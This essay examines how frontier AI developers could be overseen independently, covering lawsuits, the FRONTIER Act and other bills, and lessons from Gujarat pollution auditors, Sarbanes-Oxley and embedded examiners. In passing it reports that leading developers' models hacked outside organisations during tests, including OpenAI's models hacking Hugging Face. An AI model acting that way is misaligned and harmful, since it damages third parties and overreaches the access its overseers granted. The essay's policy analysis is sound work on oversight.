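### Would earlier rules have aimed at the wrong risks?

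Some people think the delay was useful because a legislature that rushed to regulate generative AI in early 2023 might have focused on students' essays and fake images, and missed models that can hack companies. The AI Act partly supports this view. Its first draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators have had to postpone its rules for high-risk uses before they applied to anyone.

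California's SB 1047 is evidence that proposed rules do not always trail the technology. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to guard against catastrophic cyberattacks. Critics said in 2024 that it dealt with speculative dangers. Two years later, three leading developers had admitted that their models hacked outside organisations during tests. Those harms fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe, but they were the general kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

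The argument for waiting until more is known is stronger against detailed technical requirements than against inspection powers. An official can demand access to an unreleased model without having predicted what will be wrong with it. If Europe had given the AI Office that power in 2024, the office could have used it on whatever risk turned up. Waiting for better knowledge is also a problem because companies hold much of it.

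### The law that already applied

Generative AI has always been subject to law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month while it made changes. In January 2026, British and European regulators opened investigations under existing online platform laws within weeks of xAI's Grok producing sexualised images of real people.

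Private lawsuits have produced the largest payments. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. The case depended on ordinary copyright law, and the settlement is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The case later settled, so there was no final ruling on whether a chatbot is legally a product. In Europe, a revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

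A regulator or court applying an old, broad law can therefore move faster than a legislature, which supports Dickinson's preference for general standards. But such laws mostly help after an injury, and proving that a particular model caused it can be very hard without the developer's records. The Commission proposed a directive to make this easier for people harmed by AI but abandoned it in 2025.

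### The suit against five developers

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 will test whether existing law can restrict AI development. Nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

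California's unfair competition law is unusually broad and lets judges order a company to stop a practice. But a private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can sometimes count staff time spent responding to the practice as a loss. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that building a powerful model is unfair to the public even though it has not yet caused the harm they fear. The companies can reply that warning about a risk is not admitting wrongdoing, and that state legislators considered this risk and chose to require disclosure.

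A court therefore seems unlikely to order a stop to frontier development. The suit could still matter if it survives the companies' early motions to dismiss, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Lawyers neither chosen nor paid by the developers would read those documents, though the developers would probably ask the judge to keep the most revealing ones secret.

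## What would make oversight independent of the companies it checks?

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists tested whether pollution auditors report more honestly when the factories they check no longer choose or pay them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator, which could close a plant that broke the limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit, although true emissions were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but when other engineers repeated the measurements, they found that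 59 per cent did.

For two years, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
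4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned more.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Many of them were auditing other plants under the old rules at the same time, and they reported less truthfully there, so the difference came from the rules and not from the auditors' characters. The new rules also reduced the plants' pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

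The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each one mattered. A hypothetical example suggests that they reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million of future work from a client if it overlooks a problem, but would lose a licence worth $20 million if an inspector caught it. If inspectors recheck one audit in five and spot nine false reports in ten, the expected loss from lying is 0.2 × 0.9 × $20 million, or $3.6 million, which is less than the $5 million gain. Rechecking two audits in five doubles the expected loss to $7.2 million, making honesty more profitable. But if those rechecks spotted only half of the false reports, the expected loss would be $4 million, again less than the gain. Assigning auditors centrally removes the $5 million gain, so even rare and unreliable rechecks would be enough to make honesty more profitable.

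### How far the trial applies to AI

Rechecks of AI evaluations would be unreliable because the field has no settled standards. Gujarat's legal limit was 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and any competent engineer could measure whether a chimney met it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, by contrast, varied widely with its assumptions. Two honest teams could disagree just as much, so an inspector would struggle to tell a lenient report from a reasonable one. Rechecking is therefore less useful for AI than for chimneys, and assignment is more useful.

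Assigning auditors by random draw requires a large pool of them, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. In a draw among three candidates, a developer has a good chance of getting its favourite.

A developer also has more ways to hide a problem than a factory does. It could give an assigned evaluator an older version of the model, or too little time with it, and even an honest report could then be wrong. Random assignment would do little to prevent this unless the evaluator also had a legal right to examine the model.

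The auditors in Gujarat often invented numbers, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything like that. The known effects of their dependence on developers are milder, such as redactions and omitted details. Reform would therefore probably improve AI evaluations less than it improved Gujarat's pollution reports.

### What Congress changed after Enron

American accounting reform instead let companies keep paying their auditors but restricted other ties between them. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting, so Andersen put both incomes at risk if it audited honestly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbade auditors to sell most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and made audit staff wait a year before taking a top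 finance job at a client.

Listed companies must fund the act's new inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through a fee that depends mainly on their market value. Although the industry pays for its own oversight, no company can stop paying because it dislikes a result.

Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in America. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with ones the board could inspect. He found that those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls, even though clients still chose and paid them.

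It did not make auditors reliable, though. The board found that in 39 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal exams.

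Congress could quickly copy the waiting period and the compulsory fee for AI, since neither depends on settled standards. Inspecting the auditors would be harder without settled standards.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, would require "large" AI developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Illinois will have a similar requirement. The bill defines a "large" developer as a company that trains the largest models and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

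Developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion count as "very large" and would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. These organisations would be private and licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. They would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use. A developer could therefore fail for having a weak framework even if it had followed that framework perfectly, which would correct the main flaw in the Illinois audit.

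The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer simultaneously.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations.
3. The verifier has another seven days to say whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the verifier's opinion to the under secretary.
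5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

The simultaneous report is a big improvement over METR's terms because the developer could not redact anything before the government read it. The verifier could see whatever it reasonably needed and would have to describe any limits on its access. The public would see less, because developers could redact trade secrets and security details, and the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. However, an official could ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad.

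The July version is much weaker on selection and payment. The developer would choose its verifier from the licensed organisations and pay it. The under secretary would have to write rules against conflicts of interest, and could revoke a verifier's licence if the safeguards it had approved proved inadequate. A verifier could defend itself by showing that it had recommended a fix that would have worked, but the developer ignored it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but also to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations.

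The verifier could only recommend those changes, and the bill does not oblige a developer to adopt them. The developer would have to explain its plans on time or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The government's main way to force a change would be an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary found again that the risk was imminent. A model whose dangers were serious but not imminent could therefore stay on sale despite repeated bad reports.

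The summary also describes emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Critics objected to a similar limit in Anthropic's leaked bill. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

### OpenAI's support and Trahan's revision

On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind.

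OpenAI's endorsement makes it harder for other developers to call outside audits unworkable. But it committed OpenAI to very little, since Illinois will require an audit from 2028 anyway, and under the July version OpenAI could choose its own verifier.

Trahan's November revision guarantees evaluators access, has the government assign them, lets officials order corrections, and creates a federal office to run the system. These changes address the July version's biggest weaknesses on selection and enforcement, and they put much more at stake for the companies. OpenAI gave its support two months before the revision, so it had not agreed to these changes. Its reaction to an assigned evaluator will be better evidence than that support of how much independence it will accept.

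Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with two newer ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* and describe the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main approach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government-assigned evaluators, under the November revision | Introduced in July; revised by Trahan in November |
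| SAFE AI Act | Required safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with emergency powers | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, a couple of weeks before the draft. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, says in the announcement that the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes". The evaluators' independence will depend on who picks them and who pays them. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

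The FRONTIER Act had made little formal progress by the autumn. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it that month. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted to add rules to the bill on containing models after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

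### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and then assign them to audits. Developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly.

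Because the fee would be optional, Anthropic might join to show that it had nothing to hide, while a careless developer could stay out and spend the money on chips. The government could make membership more attractive by buying AI only from members, but a developer with little government business could still refuse. A compulsory fee like the one for accounting therefore seems better.

Congress came close to adopting a similar system for credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate bonds. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board. Supporters of an AI clearinghouse should probably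 expect opponents to call for a study too, since the request would sound reasonable and the study could easily be forgotten.

### What a pooled fee would cost

Suppose the fund covers six developers, each releasing four major models a year. Ten people spend ten weeks assessing each model. Each developer also has a permanent team of ten evaluators, and a second team repeats about a fifth of the assessments.

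| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model assessments | 24 at $5 million each, including computing | $120 million |
| Permanent teams | 60 people at $1 million each, including overheads | $60 million |
| Repeat assessments | 5 at $5 million each | $25 million |
| Running the fund and assigning auditors | Fixed budget | $20 million |
| **Total** | | **$225 million** |

That is more than 22 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, but only $37.5 million for each developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in that much revenue in under five hours. If the true cost were ten times as high, Anthropic's share would be about two days of revenue.

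Equal shares would be harder on smaller companies. A developer that only just counted as very large under the July bill, with revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, would pay 2.2 per cent of its revenue, compared with 0.06 per cent for Anthropic. Sarbanes-Oxley's audit of financial controls was similarly expensive for small companies relative to their size, so Congress permanently exempted the smallest in 2010.

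A fee proportional to company size would fix most of this. If the six developers together earned $225 billion a year from AI, the rate would be 0.1 per cent, so Anthropic would pay about $68 million and the smaller company $1.7 million. A fee on total revenue would charge Google largely for its advertising, so spending on AI development, which the July bill already defines, might be a fairer base.

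Delay could cost developers far more than the fee. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 per cent, releasing it four weeks late would cost the company about $260 million, seven times its equal share of the fund. So developers will probably fight harder over deadlines than over the fee. An evaluator that starts during training, or already has a team inside the company, could avoid much of the delay.

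### Too few evaluators

Funding is easier to find than specialists. The assessments, repeats and permanent teams in this example would need about 126 specialists, roughly as many as UK AISI's whole technical staff.

Strict independence rules would further shrink the pool of potential evaluators. The July bill would license only organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry. A strict official might reject METR for accepting free use of the companies' models, and would have a stronger reason to reject Accenture, which sells services built on Claude. Tougher rules also drove many small accounting firms out of the market, and more than 600 stopped auditing listed companies in the years after Sarbanes-Oxley. Research suggests that these firms had done worse work than those that stayed, so their exit may not have hurt investors, but AI has too few potential evaluators to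 lose many of them.

The July bill partly accounts for the shortage. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, such as biological tests, and would be immune from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a disaster. The immunity would help small nonprofits that could never insure against such a claim, but it would also give verifiers one less reason to be careful. Companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed, and Congress would receive a yearly report on whether there were enough verifiers.

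The companies that signed the White House accord will have to hire auditors before any federal system exists to accredit them. If they hire friendly consultancies, those consultancies may later have the best claim to experience when officials license auditors.

### Checklists and judgement

An auditor with a precise standard can treat the audit as a checklist, confirming that the developer wrote a policy, ran the tests in it and got a manager's signature, without asking whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model. Developers can also learn to pass a fixed set of tests.

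The July bill goes to the other extreme. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how to measure whether they do. Two honest verifiers could disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies a small chance of an engineered pandemic. A developer that could choose its verifier would choose the more optimistic one.

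Precise standards encourage checklists, but bias is almost impossible to detect when standards are vague. A sensible compromise would be to set precise standards for what people can already check, such as whether the evaluator had the final model and enough time, and to leave the overall judgement to experts the developer did not pick. Repeat assessments could then at least show how much expert opinion varied, which would be useful to know even if nobody had cheated.

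### Federally funded research centres

Research centres such as MITRE could assess AI models. Mingyan Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists recommended them for checking the government's hacking benchmarks. Federal rules require these centres to avoid conflicts of interest and generally forbid them to compete with private companies. In return, they can see secret and commercially sensitive information that ordinary contractors cannot.

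The Aerospace Corporation, one of these centres, is a good precedent. It independently checks whether the rockets that carry American military satellites are ready to launch. It doesn't build rockets, so it gains nothing from approving a bad one.

Such an assessor would still depend on the government, which could classify its findings. It might therefore be most useful for the repeat assessments, where it and private auditors would check each other's results.

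### Evaluators inside the companies

In early December, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports. A committee normally can't hear a new California bill for 30 days, so the first vote will be in 2027 at the earliest.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal examiners work inside the leading developers, with full access to their facilities and models, and review safeguards while a model is still in training. They would cover national security but not business decisions or what a chatbot may say. Federal agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear materials and dangerous germs.

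METR's team at Anthropic has shown that outsiders can work embedded in an AI company. But Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a law would give examiners a right to stay. An embedded examiner also sees how a company behaves day to day, which is much harder to stage than its behavior during a two-week test.

Examiners can lose their independence if they become too familiar with the company they check. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that examiners stationed in the big banks had been too deferential to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants but limits how long they may stay at one site. AI examiners would need a similar limit.

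Rotation creates its own problem, because an examiner who moves from OpenAI to Google would know OpenAI's research plans. Examiners could keep full records on secure computers at the developer's premises, which would protect those plans without the ban on note-taking that Illinois will let developers impose. A ban on working for a rival for a year or two would also help, but it might deter good candidates.

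Who employs an auditor matters as much as where the auditor works. American law lets employees of aircraft makers carry out some safety approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, employees in this role told investigators that managers had pressured them. California could face a similar problem if it let developers hire and pay their resident auditors.

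### Who controls the assigning body?

If developers don't choose their auditors, someone else must. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses verifiers and would alone decide on emergency orders. The Commerce Department also promotes AI exports. A president who wanted to interfere would need to influence only one or two officials.

A more independent agency may no longer be possible. The Federation's clearinghouse memo cites recent Supreme Court decisions that weakened such agencies, including one about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. Even the accounting board, which Congress set up as a private corporation, has faced political pressure. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate.

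Assigning auditors to companies by public lottery would make interference harder, because an official couldn't send a lenient auditor to a friend's company. The official could still decide which auditors entered the lottery, so the accreditation rules would have to be public too, with a right to appeal to a court.

Sending the findings to several people at once would also help protect oversight. The July bill would let state attorneys general receive verifiers' reports and sue over violations, so a federal official could not easily bury a bad result. But a state's lawsuit would have to stop while a federal one about the same violations was under way, so an administration that wanted to help a developer could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply.
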